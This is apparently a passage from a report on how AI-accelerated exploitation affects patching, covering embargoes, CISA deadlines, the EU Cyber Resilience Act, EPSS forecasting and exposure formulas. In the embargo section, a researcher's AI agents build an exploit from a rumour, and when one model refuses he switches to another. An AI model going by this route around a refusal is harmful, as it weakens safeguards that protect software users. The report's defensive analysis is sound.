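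Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) quotes Verizon summing up the problem as "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time for patching all of them". However, a tenfold increase in fixes does not mean ten times the work, because Microsoft bundles its Windows fixes, and an administrator who installs the monthly update gets hundreds of them together. The extra work is mainly testing a larger update and dealing with products outside the bundle.

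The number of flaws that attackers exploit has not grown as fast as the number found. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 Microsoft flaws up to the end of November, 4.7 times the total for 2025, but Microsoft had marked only 21 as exploited, compared with 23 in 2025. Attackers may still exploit some of the recent flaws. So far, the number of urgent patches has not grown much, but they have become harder to find among the rest.

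### Updating automatically, and without a restart

Automatic updates are the most effective way to shorten the wait between release and installation, because nobody has to remember to install them. Suppliers reduce the risk of another outage like CrowdStrike's by sending an update to a small group first and expanding only if nothing breaks. But as soon as the first group has the patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. If a supplier spreads a release over ten days, attackers have up to ten days to exploit the flaw in the last group's systems before they are patched.

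Some patches can be installed without a restart, which removes another obstacle. The update changes the program while it runs, usually by redirecting calls from the faulty code to a corrected copy in memory. Parts of Linux and of some Windows editions can be patched this way. A fix that changes how a program arranges its data is harder to apply, because the running program has already stored data in the old arrangement. Those Windows editions still need a restart about every three months to install a new baseline. Administrators who test patches before installing them also still need as much time for testing.

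Another danger of installing updates at once is that the update itself may be malicious. LWN describes a November 2025 analysis by the developer William Woodruff of ten prominent attacks on open-source software, several of which involved malicious code planted in a trusted package. Once a malicious version was in use, security companies or researchers usually detected it in less than a week. Woodruff therefore recommends a "cooldown", in which developers wait some days before using a new version of a package.

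Cooldowns can delay security fixes along with other updates. The PaperCut campaign's last recorded break-in came six days after the patch, so a company that had applied a seven-day cooldown to PaperCut would have been open to attack throughout the campaign. Companies can exempt security fixes from the wait, but an attacker who controls a package can label a malicious version as a security fix. A sensible compromise is to wait before installing routine updates and have someone check urgent ones quickly. However, this makes patching depend on a person again, and small organisations often have nobody to do the checking.

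### Releasing fixes sooner

More frequent releases shorten how long a finished fix waits for release. If developers finish fixes at random times, the average wait is half the interval between releases, or about 15 days for a monthly schedule and 3.5 days for a weekly one. Google moved Chrome from fortnightly to weekly security updates in 2023, which by this arithmetic saves 3.5 days on average. The benefit goes to people whose browsers update automatically. A company that spends two weeks testing each release can't keep up with weekly updates and will probably install them in batches.

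AI can also help developers write fixes. PentesterLab (2026) recounts having argued that AI had given defenders the advantage by helping maintainers understand reports, write patches and deploy them much faster. But Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a popular program for copying files to online storage, received about 20 reports of security flaws in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. According to Willison (2026), about three-quarters contained something worth examining, and dealing with them took a huge amount of time even though AI tools helped to sort them and suggest fixes.

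Someone also has to check that a fix is complete. In May 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that developers had not fully repaired a serious Linux flaw called Copy Fail, and proposed a further patch. AI is useful for such checks, but an AI-written fix can also be incomplete.

If AI doubles the number of fixes and users install them no faster, attackers will have twice as many patches to study, even if every fix is perfect. Writing fixes faster therefore reduces the danger from zero-days but increases the supply of N-days unless installation speeds up too.

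GitHub has also become slower to assign CVE numbers to rclone's flaws, taking three to four weeks by August 2026 instead of two or three days. Craig-Wood now releases some fixes before the number is assigned. A company that searches its systems for CVE numbers may miss these fixes, while attackers can still learn of the flaws by reading the code.

### Embargoes and rumours

When a flaw affects many organisations, the people who know about it often agree to an embargo, keeping it secret until a set date so that everyone can prepare an update. Some Linux developers discuss a flaw's security consequences on a private list but publish the code change openly, without saying that it fixes a security flaw.

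Kim's patch followed this practice and showed its weakness. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (Jericho, 2026) describes how the security researcher Brad Spengler linked to the change without comment, as he often does with changes that quietly fix vulnerabilities. Another researcher, known as _SiCk, worked out the flaw from the public change alone, wrote a working exploit and published it on 7 May, five days before the embargo was due to end.

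Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language, thinks attackers may now need even less than that. In August 2026 OCaml developers shared a patch for discussion. Discussion normally takes a few days, and a release follows a week or two later. According to the account Willison quotes, a website was receiving suspicious requests within about ten minutes. They contained disguised versions of the characters that mean "go up one folder", which can trick a faulty server into handing over private files. Madhavapeddy took the requests as a sign that automated systems were watching the public code.

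He then tried the attack himself. His AI agents found the exploit from only a rough description of the flaw, so he could have used it well before the public patch. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to a DeepSeek model. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes his conclusion that "just the *rumour* of a security issue" seems to be enough.

The ten-minute probes are weaker evidence, because automated scanners send similar requests to websites all day and the timing could be a coincidence. The experiment with his own agents is more convincing, because an attacker can learn from a rumour which program to search and what kind of mistake to look for. But the experiment covered only one flaw, of a kind much easier to exploit than the memory flaws in most of the benchmark tests. A rumour about the Windows kernel would probably help an attacker less.

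If Madhavapeddy is right even about web software, maintainers have to keep more than the code secret during an embargo, because an advance notice that a named program will get a security update on Tuesday could reveal the flaw. PentesterLab compares the maintainers to the Allied codebreakers in the Second World War, who could not act on every message they read without revealing that they had broken the German cipher.

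Projects can respond in several ways, each with a drawback. They can write fixes in private until release, as Barth and colleagues recommended for Firefox, but then they lose the public review that catches bad fixes. They can shorten embargoes, which leaves less time for leaks but also gives distributors less time to prepare updates. Or they can refuse embargoes altogether, as the maintainer of libxml2, a widely used program for reading structured documents, did in 2025. Brockmeier (2025) reports in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* that the maintainer did this because many organisations rely on the software but few help to maintain it.

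Madhavapeddy's proposals include private development, continuous releases and "virtual patching", according to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog. Virtual patching means that a company that carries a website's traffic blocks requests that would trigger the flaw. This can protect thousands of sites before their owners install a patch, but it doesn't stop attacks that take another route, such as a malicious file in an email.

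### CISA's three-day deadline

Governments can also order organisations to patch sooner. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued in June to American federal civilian agencies, explains that attackers' use of AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. The directive replaced a rule that generally gave agencies 14 days to fix newer flaws in CISA's catalogue and six months to fix older ones.

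The new deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the system from the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether the attack would give total or only partial control of the system. CISA publishes the last three answers for every CVE, and the agency running the system has to determine the first. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sorts the 16 possible combinations of answers into five deadlines.

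| Deadline | Flaws it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | In CISA's catalogue and gives total control |
| 3 days | Some others, such as an unlisted flaw on an exposed system that attackers can automate and that gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalogue, and several high-risk combinations outside it |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an unlisted, automatable flaw on an internal system that gives partial control |
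| Next major upgrade or rebuild | Flaws for which all four answers are favourable |

The short deadlines are feasible because the long ones free up time. When CISA tried the scheme on one large agency's systems, only 1 percent of cases had to be fixed in three days, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. The scheme uses effort better than treating every listed flaw alike, and a private company could copy it. The check for intruders also matters because a patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside.

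The PHP2Shell flaws show the main weakness of CISA's deadlines, which is that an agency can meet one and still have been open to attack for more than a week. CISA listed the flaws on 26 October 2026 and gave agencies until 29 October to address them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). The deadline fell eight days after the patch and 12 days after the first attempt on Amazon's decoys. Agencies get longer for less serious flaws. For an exploited Outlook flaw in November, they had until the end of the month (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*).

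In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and pointed out that the directive does not address flaws with no patch. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the full set of deadlines, so nobody yet knows how many can meet them. The earlier directive did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, according to SecurityWeek.

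Deferring 60 percent of cases also relies on attackers continuing to ignore them. If CISA later adds one of these flaws to its catalogue, the deadline shortens at once, but by then someone has already exploited it. Deferral was safer when writing an exploit for an obscure flaw cost more than the attack could earn.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in December 2024, regulates the makers of software and connected devices rather than the organisations that use them. It requires manufacturers to assess risks, fix flaws "without delay" and supply security updates during a declared support period. Manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since September 2026, and most of the other duties begin in December 2027.

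Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, argues that this approach depends on four unstated assumptions: finding flaws takes scarce human skill, a manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws when it goes on sale, exploitation is rare enough to stand out, and fixes keep pace with discovery. In his view, the law can cope with the failure of the first assumption by letting manufacturers prioritize among more flaws. He thinks it cannot cope with the failure of the other three, because a product that passed every check can become easy to attack without anyone changing it.

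Mayoral-Vilches's evidence that the last assumption fails is a series in which the median time-to-exploit falls from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. Such a series can suffer from right truncation, where recent medians look too short because vulnerabilities that will be exploited later aren't yet counted. The curve he cites also doesn't reach a median of one day until 2028, although the data had already reached zero in 2025. He works for Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of AI security agents he proposes as the remedy.

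The argument is still persuasive without that series. The Pixel results show that a manufacturer taking a month to release a fix for a public flaw now leaves attackers ample time to exploit it. Besides fast fixes, the Act calls for automatic security updates by default where practical, and for designs that limit what attackers can reach and how much damage they can do.

Its larger gap is that it doesn't cover installation. A manufacturer can comply by releasing a fix the same day, even if a hospital then leaves its scanner unpatched until a technician's yearly visit.

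## Predicting which flaws will be exploited

Most organisations can't patch everything at once, so they have to guess which flaws attackers will use. The best-known public forecast is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a daily estimate of the probability that attackers will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. EPSS picks out exploited flaws far more efficiently than severity scores do, but it is much weaker on new flaws, and its scores often rise only after CISA has listed a flaw as exploited. Cheap AI-written exploits could make it less accurate, because its training data comes from a time when exploits were scarce.

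### How EPSS produces a score

The first version, described in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, estimated the chance that a flaw would be exploited within 12 months of disclosure. It used only 16 facts about each flaw and fitted in a spreadsheet. Security teams plan patching about a month ahead, so they found a 12-month forecast impractical, and the second version switched to 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores for free.

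*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which uses 1,477 inputs for every CVE. Most are yes-or-no facts, such as whether Microsoft made the software or whether the description mentions "code execution". Others cover the flaw's age, its severity ratings, how often people mentioned it on Twitter, whether exploit code is public and whether CISA has listed it.

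Training the model also requires labels, the outcomes it learns to predict. These came from four organisations, including GreyNoise, that run decoys and intrusion detectors around the world. Each label records whether any of them saw an attempt to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day. An attempt counts even if it failed or the target did not have the flaw. From mid-2016 to the end of 2022, the sensors recorded attempts on 12,243 flaws, or 6.4 percent of all published CVEs.

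The model is a set of decision trees. Each tree sorts flaws into groups through a chain of questions, such as whether exploit code is public and whether the flaw is less than a year old, and gives each group an estimate. Training builds one tree, then a second that corrects the first one's errors, and so on. The final probability combines the estimates from all the trees.

Every day, the system updates the inputs and calculates new scores. If someone publishes an exploit for a flaw on Tuesday, the flaw's score can rise on Wednesday. But the weight the model gives to a published exploit stays the same until the developers train a new version.

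EPSS scores are meant to be true probabilities, so attackers should exploit about ten of every 100 flaws that score 0.10. Jacobs and colleagues found a close match between predicted and observed rates. They also report a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, of 0.0162, where zero is perfect. Low Brier scores are easy to get when the event is rare. Attackers exploited about 4 percent of flaws in the test month, so giving every flaw a 4 percent chance would have scored about 0.04. EPSS reduced that error by roughly 60 percent.

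### Coverage and efficiency

Coverage and efficiency measure how well a patching rule works. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule flags for patching. Efficiency is the share of flagged flaws that attackers go on to exploit. A rule that flags every flaw has full coverage but very low efficiency.

If an organisation had 10,000 flaws typical of the whole CVE list, attackers would exploit about 405 of them in the next 30 days, at the rates Jacobs and colleagues measured in December 2022. The table compares two EPSS thresholds with a common severity-based rule, patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more.

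| Rule | Flaws to patch | Exploited flaws caught | Exploited flaws missed | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS of 0.36 or more | 350 | 275 | 130 | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 730 | 332 | 73 | 45.5% | 82% |
| CVSS of 7 or more | 5,810 | 333 | 72 | 5.7% | 82.1% |

Lowering the EPSS threshold means patching 380 more flaws, of which attackers will use 57, or about one in seven. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many patches the organisation can handle. The severity rule catches almost as many of the flaws attackers will use as the lower EPSS threshold does, but takes eight times as much work.

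The current version, the fifth, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, the company that maintains the model, reports that this version scores 0.633 for how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. On the same data, the fourth version scored 0.514, random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The third version's score of 0.78 in 2022 can't be fairly compared with these because the flaws and the attack data have changed too much since then. For example, the fourth version added detections of malware and of attacks on individual computers to its labels, according to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*.

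Outsiders cannot repeat these tests because FIRST does not share the model or its underlying data, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out. But they can compare the published daily scores with other records of exploitation, and in those comparisons the scores look less accurate.

### How EPSS does on new flaws

In December 2022 the sensors recorded attempts to exploit almost 8,000 flaws, about two-thirds of all the flaws targeted in six and a half years of recordings. Most of that month's targets had therefore almost certainly been attacked before. A model can achieve high coverage by identifying flaws that attackers use every month, but an organisation that has already patched those needs to know which flaw attackers will start using next.

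Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested this more directly in *Ties at the Top*, using the fourth version of EPSS. They took flaws published between mid-March and December 2025 and looked up each one's scores 30 days after publication. They selected the top 5 percent by EPSS and the top 5 percent by CVSS, and counted how many in each group CISA added to its catalogue over the next 180 days. The EPSS group included 16 of the 40 flaws that CISA added, and the CVSS group included five.

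That is eight times what a random 5 percent would be expected to catch, but still only 40 percent coverage. For flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught three of 11 and CVSS caught four. These numbers are too small to show that EPSS had become worse. The CVSS result also depended on how the researchers broke ties, because CVSS gives so many flaws a score of 9.8. A different choice could have given it anywhere from one to five.

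The test left out flaws that CISA had already listed by day 30. CISA listed 132 of the flaws from 2025 within about seven months of publication, 92 of them in the first 30 days, including 70 in the first week. A forecast that becomes reliable after a month would come too late for most of these flaws.

*The KEV gap* (Kjoelen, 2026) examines all 740 flaws that CISA had added to its KEV catalog since the start of 2023. EPSS scores reached 0.10 before CISA's listing for only 19 percent of them, afterwards for 57 percent, and never for 23 percent. The early warnings came 201 days ahead on average. SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) reports a similar result for the 245 flaws that CISA added in 2025. A threshold of 0.10 caught about a fifth of them, and even 0.01 caught only about a third. About 17 percent had no score when defenders had to decide.

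Many EPSS scores rise after CISA lists a flaw because the listing is one of the model's inputs. Netzer (2026), in *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, followed 22 flaws that CISA listed between October 2025 and March 2026, and all 22 scores jumped two days after the listing. Netzer's employer sells a rival rating and the sample is small, but such a regular jump is hard to explain any other way. A test using scores from after the listing would therefore make EPSS look much better at prediction than it is.

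These results do not contradict the 82 percent coverage that Jacobs and colleagues reported, because CISA's catalogue and the EPSS sensors record different things. CISA lists a few hundred flaws a year, while the sensors detect attempts to exploit thousands every month. Each looks poor when judged by the other's records. For example, patching only CISA's list in December 2022 would have covered 5.9 percent of the flaws that the sensors detected attackers trying to exploit. Still, *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites another outside test, of 28,377 flaws, that found 49 percent coverage at the same threshold of 0.088. An organisation worried about new flaws should expect coverage well below 82 percent.

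All these tests mainly or entirely cover versions before the fifth, which has not been public long enough for a similar test with 180 days of follow-up.

### Combining months of scores

EPSS looks 30 days ahead, but a defender may also want to know whether attackers have probably used a flaw already. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper published by NIST, estimate this from a flaw's past EPSS scores. They divide the time since its first score into 30-day windows and take the score p from the first day of each. The chance of no exploitation in a window is 1 − p. Multiplying these chances gives the probability that nobody exploited the flaw in any window, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the probability that somebody did:

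LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

LEV stands for "likely exploited vulnerabilities". If the last window is shorter than 30 days, its score is reduced in proportion.

One of the paper's examples is CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin called SupportCandy. Over 20 windows, its score was 0 three times, 0.05 eight times and 0.06 four times. The other five scores were 0.04, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13 and 0.16. The calculation is

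1 − 0.95⁸ × 0.94⁴ × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.87 × 0.84 = 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

So a flaw that never scored above 0.16 appears to have a 70 percent chance of past exploitation.

The formula assumes that the windows are independent, so a flaw's chance of being attacked in one month doesn't depend on whether it was attacked in earlier months. Suppose instead that 100 similar flaws each score 0.06 because attackers use the same six every month and never use the other 94. The monthly scores are correct, but after 17 months the formula gives each flaw a 65 percent chance of having been exploited, when attackers have used only six of the 100.

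Real attacks do cluster on the same flaws in this way, so a flaw that nobody has attacked for a year is less likely to be attacked next month than its score suggests, and the LEV formula gives too high a figure. Mell and Spring use the same clustering to argue the opposite, that LEV is a lower bound, because an attack on a flaw makes further attacks more likely.

The paper's totals are consistent with this. Applied to all CVEs, using scores that began in 2021, the formula implies that attackers had exploited 14.6 percent by January 2025. The EPSS sensors had recorded attempts on only 6.4 percent over a longer period. The poorer quality of the early scores may explain part of the difference, and Mell and Spring say the formula's margin of error is unknown. A high LEV is a good reason to look for evidence of attacks, but the 70 percent should not be taken literally.

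Mell and Spring also propose a composite score, which is the highest of three numbers: the current EPSS score, the LEV, and 1 if a KEV catalogue lists the flaw. A listed flaw, which attackers are known to have used, therefore scores 1 even if its EPSS score is low. LEV cannot replace the catalogue, though, because no more than 60 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalogue had a LEV of at least 0.1.

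### What cheap exploits do to the forecasts

The attacks in the training data reflect what was worth doing when exploit writers were scarce. Attackers concentrated on widely used software, so a model trained on their behaviour will tend to give low scores to flaws in obscure products. Microsoft's exploitability ratings may have a similar problem. If AI makes it profitable to attack a program with few users, the EPSS scores for its flaws may stay low until sensors record the attacks and the developers retrain the model.

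The sensors may also miss those attacks. They detect only attacks they have been programmed to recognise, and most watch ordinary internet-facing systems. Jacobs and colleagues note that the sensors are poorly suited to detecting attacks on medical devices and factory controllers, which are also among the slowest systems to be patched. The researchers suggested that attackers might deliberately choose low-scoring flaws because defenders leave them unpatched. As of 2023, they knew of no evidence that anyone had done so, but the tactic would be more practical now that each exploit costs less.

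Public exploit code is a second problem, because it was the most influential group of inputs in the third version of EPSS. According to *FORGE* (2026), EPSS uses the existence of exploit code without checking that it works. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 of 2025's CVEs. The number of new flaws with an exploit in their first year rose by 16.5 percent, and much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work. VulnCheck added about 420 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers to its KEV catalogue that year, so attackers had used at most about 4 percent of the flaws with exploit code by year's end.

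In an invented example, 100 flaws have public exploit code and attackers use 30 of them, so a model learns to give such flaws a 30 percent chance of being exploited. People then use AI to write and publish nonworking exploit code for another 200 flaws, and attackers exploit only two of those. Attackers have now exploited 32 of the 300 flaws with public code, or about 11 percent, but the model still predicts 30 percent. Retraining would lower the prediction to about 11 percent, but the model still could not distinguish the 100 original flaws from the 200 new ones.

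To do that, the developers need better inputs. For the fifth version of EPSS, Empirical Security improved the program that finds and sorts published exploit code, but it has not reported how well the program recognises code that doesn't work. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) suggests using an exploit's popularity on GitHub, which EPSS does not consider. That could help, since people are less likely to recommend a broken exploit, but AI agents can create fake accounts to inflate an exploit's popularity.

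Attackers who write their own exploits leave no public code to count. VulnCheck found that about a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. The PaperCut attacker's agents wrote a private exploit within hours. If more attackers work this way, a lack of public exploit code will become a weaker sign that a flaw is safe.

AI could also distort the labels, because EPSS counts failed attempts as exploitation. Recorded attempts to exploit PHP2Shell far outnumbered confirmed successes. That flaw was dangerous, but agents could just as easily try broken exploits for hundreds of harmless ones. EPSS would then learn to predict which flaws agents target, which is less useful to defenders than predicting which flaws agents can use to break in.

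The mix of disclosed flaws is changing too. Some flaws become public because someone detected an attack, and others because a researcher or an AI system found them in the code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, points out that a large number of AI-discovered flaws lowers the zero-day share almost automatically, even if attackers use as many zero-days as before. A model trained on the older mix could overestimate the danger of the new flaws, at least until attackers start exploiting them.

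### When the attack comes before the score

Manish Bhatt, a security specialist quoted in Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, argues that when exploitation is instant, "scoring becomes a post-mortem exercise". This is true of zero-days, because EPSS scores only published CVEs. Attackers had already used almost a quarter of the flaws that VulnCheck listed as newly exploited in the first half of 2026 by the day their CVE entries appeared. EPSS's earlier spreadsheet version could score a flaw without a CVE number, but the developers gave that up to make the scores more accurate. Projects such as rclone now wait weeks for a number after releasing a fix, and EPSS has no score for the flaw during that time.

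However, the first attack on a flaw is rarely the last. By the time the AI-assisted PaperCut campaign began, four days after the patch, news of earlier attacks had given PaperCut's customers enough reason to act without a probability. The EPSS developers state, in guidance that Mell and Spring reproduce, that evidence of exploitation should override the score and that EPSS works best "just below the obvious". Anthropic likewise advises patching everything on the KEV list first and then everything above a chosen EPSS threshold, in a passage quoted in Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part*.

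Ranking the remaining flaws is useful only if attackers ignore most of them. Caleb Sima, another security specialist quoted by Zero Day Clock, warns that attackers have exploits for fewer than 5 percent of flaws today and that AI could raise this to 60 percent. If attackers used 60 percent of flaws, ranking would save little work, because a flaw picked at random would probably be one they used. But even if AI can write exploits for most flaws in some kinds of software, as the JavaScript tests suggest, attackers may still use only the few that reach many victims or valuable ones. VulnCheck's figures for 2026 show no rise in the share of flaws that attackers use.

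If almost any flaw is easy to exploit, the difficulty of writing an exploit no longer separates dangerous flaws from harmless ones, and a good forecast would depend more on the number of exposed systems and the value of what they hold. EPSS captures some of this through the vendor's name, but it has no information about any particular organisation. Two companies with the same flaw get the same score, even if one has the affected server on the internet and the other has switched it off. This limitation is real, although Empirical Security points it out to promote its own product, which trains models on a customer's systems.

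Daily updates help when warning signs appear days or weeks before an attack, as they did in the one-fifth of cases where EPSS gave early warning of CISA's listing. They help little against an attacker who goes from patch to break-in in four hours.

Retraining works better for slow changes in attackers' habits than for fast ones. According to Empirical Security, the third version's accuracy fell only slightly over two years, so those habits had not been changing quickly. But those two years ended in March 2025, before AI could write exploits as well as it does now, and the next version took another 15 months. A press release from Empirical Security (2026) says it was trained partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind", although a model can learn how attackers use AI only from attacks that have already happened. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found that switching to the new version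 barely changed the average score of the same flaws, so the new version does not rate flaws in general as much more dangerous than before.

EPSS is therefore still a good way to decide which flaws to patch first among those with no reported attacks, but a low score is a poor reason to leave a flaw unpatched. In the example of 10,000 flaws, the 9,270 below the lower threshold include 73 that attackers will use within a month. Any given flaw in that group is unlikely to be attacked, but the organisation can't tell which 73 will be. If updates install automatically, it can patch most of the group without having to choose.

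## Calculating exposure from exploit timing and patch uptake

How long a flaw leaves an organisation open to attack depends on when an exploit appears and how quickly administrators install the patch. A short formula combining the two shows that earlier exploits remove most of the protection that quick patchers used to have, but take little from slow patchers, who had little to begin with. Models that also account for limited staff and growing numbers of attackers produce more alarming results, but small changes in the assumptions alter those results a great deal.

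### One flaw

Take the patch uptake curve S(t), the share of systems still unpatched t days after the patch's release, and suppose a working exploit appears on day T. The share open to attack at that moment is S(T). After that, each unpatched system adds one day of exposure per day, so the exposure per system is the area under the uptake curve from T onward:

exposure = ∫ S(t) dt, from t = T to infinity.

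If administrators patch half of the remaining systems every h days, then S(t) = 2^(−t/h), and the area is

exposure = (h / ln 2) × 2^(−T/h).

Here h / ln 2 is the average time a system waits for its patch (ln 2 is about 0.69), and 2^(−T/h) is the share still waiting when the exploit appears. The result is an average over the whole fleet, including systems already patched by then. For a fleet of 1,000 computers, an average exposure of 57.2 days totals 57,200 system-days.

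Two invented fleets illustrate the formula. The slow fleet has a half-life of 43 days, which is Verizon's median patching time treated as a half-life. The fast fleet patches 90 percent of its computers in seven days, as centrally managed Windows updates can, which implies a half-life of 2.1 days.

| Exploit appears | Slow fleet: share open | Slow fleet: exposure (days) | Quick fleet: share open | Quick fleet: exposure (days) |
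|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 22 | 70% | 43.5 | 0.07% | 0.002 |
| Day 5 | 92% | 57.2 | 19% | 0.6 |
| Day 0.5 | 99% | 61.5 | 85% | 2.6 |
| 7 days before the patch | 100% | 69.0 | 100% | 10.0 |

When the exploit arrives on day 0.5 instead of day 5, the slow fleet gains 4.3 days of exposure, an increase of 8 percent. The quick fleet gains 2.0 days, but its exposure more than quadruples. The added exposure is the area under the curve between the two dates, so it cannot exceed 4.5 days. The slow fleet gains nearly that much because it has patched few computers by day 5.

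The median exploit development time in RAND's pre-AI study was 22 days. At that pace, the quick fleet had about three minutes of exposure per computer. An exploit developed in half a day raises this more than a thousandfold. But switching from the slow schedule to the quick one prevents 59 days of exposure per computer when exploits take half a day, up from 43.5 days when they took 22.

### Long tails and zero-days

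More systems in real fleets stay unpatched for a long time than a constant half-life implies. In the curve fitted earlier to Abbasi's data, 9 percent of systems never get the patch and the rest have a half-life of 15.5 days. Total exposure under that curve is infinite, so an analyst has to choose a cut-off, such as one year.

If an exploit appears on day 5, exposure by the end of the year is 48.7 days per system, and the 9 percent of systems that are never patched account for two-thirds of it. If the exploit appears after half a day instead, exposure rises by 4.0 days. Defenders could more than offset that increase by halving the half-life for the systems that do get patched, which would save 10.2 days, or by bringing half of the never-patched systems into the normal schedule, which would save 15.4.

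If 2 percent of the quick fleet's computers never get the patch, an earlier exploit raises its exposure over the year from 7.8 days to 9.8. That is an increase of about a quarter, compared with a quadrupling when every computer gets patched. The large proportional increase applies only to organisations that patch quickly and know about all their machines.

Android kernels can stay exposed for months after a fix is public in Linux. Shehada and Qian found 915 cases in which a version of Google's Android kernel had no fix for a flaw, and could set a minimum exposure for 196 of them. Counted from the first public fix in Linux, the median was at least 147 days and the longest was 715. For 114 of the 196, the count stopped because support for that version had ended, so people still using it remained exposed. When Shehada and Qian counted from the CVE's publication instead, only 82 of the 196 had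 any measurable exposure. Starting from CVE publication is right only if attackers ignore code changes until someone labels them as security fixes.

For a zero-day, T is negative. No patch exists before day 0, so S(t) is 1 until then and the exposure is the head start plus h / ln 2. In the table's last row, seven of the quick fleet's ten days of exposure would remain however fast it patched. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* reports that organisations fixed 88 percent of 52 prominent flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them, but attackers had exploits for half of the 52 before disclosure. If all the flaws in that half are among the 88 percent, faster patching could have changed the outcome for about 20 flaws. Qualys chose well-known attacks, so the 88 percent doesn't describe exploited flaws in general.

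Putting Mandiant's average of minus 7 days into the formula would understate exposure. Suppose again that attackers use 70 percent of flaws 27 days before the patch and 30 percent 40 days after it, which averages to about minus 7. For the quick fleet, the average date gives an exposure of 10 days, but calculating each group separately and then averaging gives 21. The late exploits make the average date later but add almost no exposure, because the quick fleet has mostly patched by then. For the slow fleet, the two methods give 69 and 72 days. A forecast therefore needs the spread of exploit dates, especially for organisations that patch quickly.

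### The 2022 model

Lohn and Jackson (2022) calculated exposure in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that predates AI capable of writing serious exploits. They multiplied the share of systems still unpatched on each day by the share of flaws that had an exploit by then. They took both curves from earlier studies. Half of systems had a given patch about 100 days after its release, and about half of flaws had an exploit within 50 days.

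On day 55, about 78 percent of systems were unpatched and 52 percent of flaws had exploits, so the exploitable share peaked at 0.78 × 0.52, or 41 percent. After a year it had fallen to 8.5 percent.

In a policy brief based on the same model, Lohn and Jackson considered what would happen if AI sped up each stage. If exploits appeared instantly, 60 percent more systems would be exposed on day 100. If AI also wrote patches instantly, the increase would still be 30 percent, because administrators would take as long as before to install them. Installing patches five times faster, with exploits still arriving at the old pace, would lower the peak by about a quarter. They write that faster installation would also cut the number exposed on day 100 "by 400 percent", which is impossible. Their formulas imply that the number would fall to about a quarter of the original.

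The model covers only the 22 percent of flaws that became public before a patch existed. For the rest, writing the patch sooner would make even less difference to the delay after disclosure. Multiplying the two curves also assumes that administrators patch no faster once an exploit exists, whereas Moody's found that they patch exploited flaws somewhat sooner. The evidence for the exploit curve is also weaker than it appears. Lohn and Jackson found that RAND's private exploit developers matched a public collection of exploits, but only by assuming that the developers had left about 80 flaws unexploited, so the comparison tested only the shape of the curve.

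The main conclusion is better supported than these inputs, because it depends on installation being the slowest stage, and the newer patching data show that installation often still is.

### Many flaws and limited staff

The single-flaw formula takes the patching rate as given, but in practice, staff who are busy with one flaw have to leave others waiting. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In the model, new flaws appear at random, and defenders discover each one after a random delay and patch them one at a time, in order of discovery. Meanwhile, attackers find the flaw, and each active attacker draws in others. Each attacker exploits the flaw once and then leaves. The outcome of interest is the average number of exploits (successful uses of a flaw) before defenders patch it.

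The table gives the rates per unit of time in the paper's main example. In the last column, AI doubles the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws and at which attackers arrive.

| Rate | Meaning | Baseline | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | New flaws | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| δ | Discovery of a given flaw by defenders | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| μ | Patching capacity | 1 | 2 |
| μ − γ | Spare patching capacity | 0.2 | 1.2 |
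| λ | New attackers drawn in by each active one | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| λ₀ | Attackers who arrive independently | 0.4 | 0.8 |
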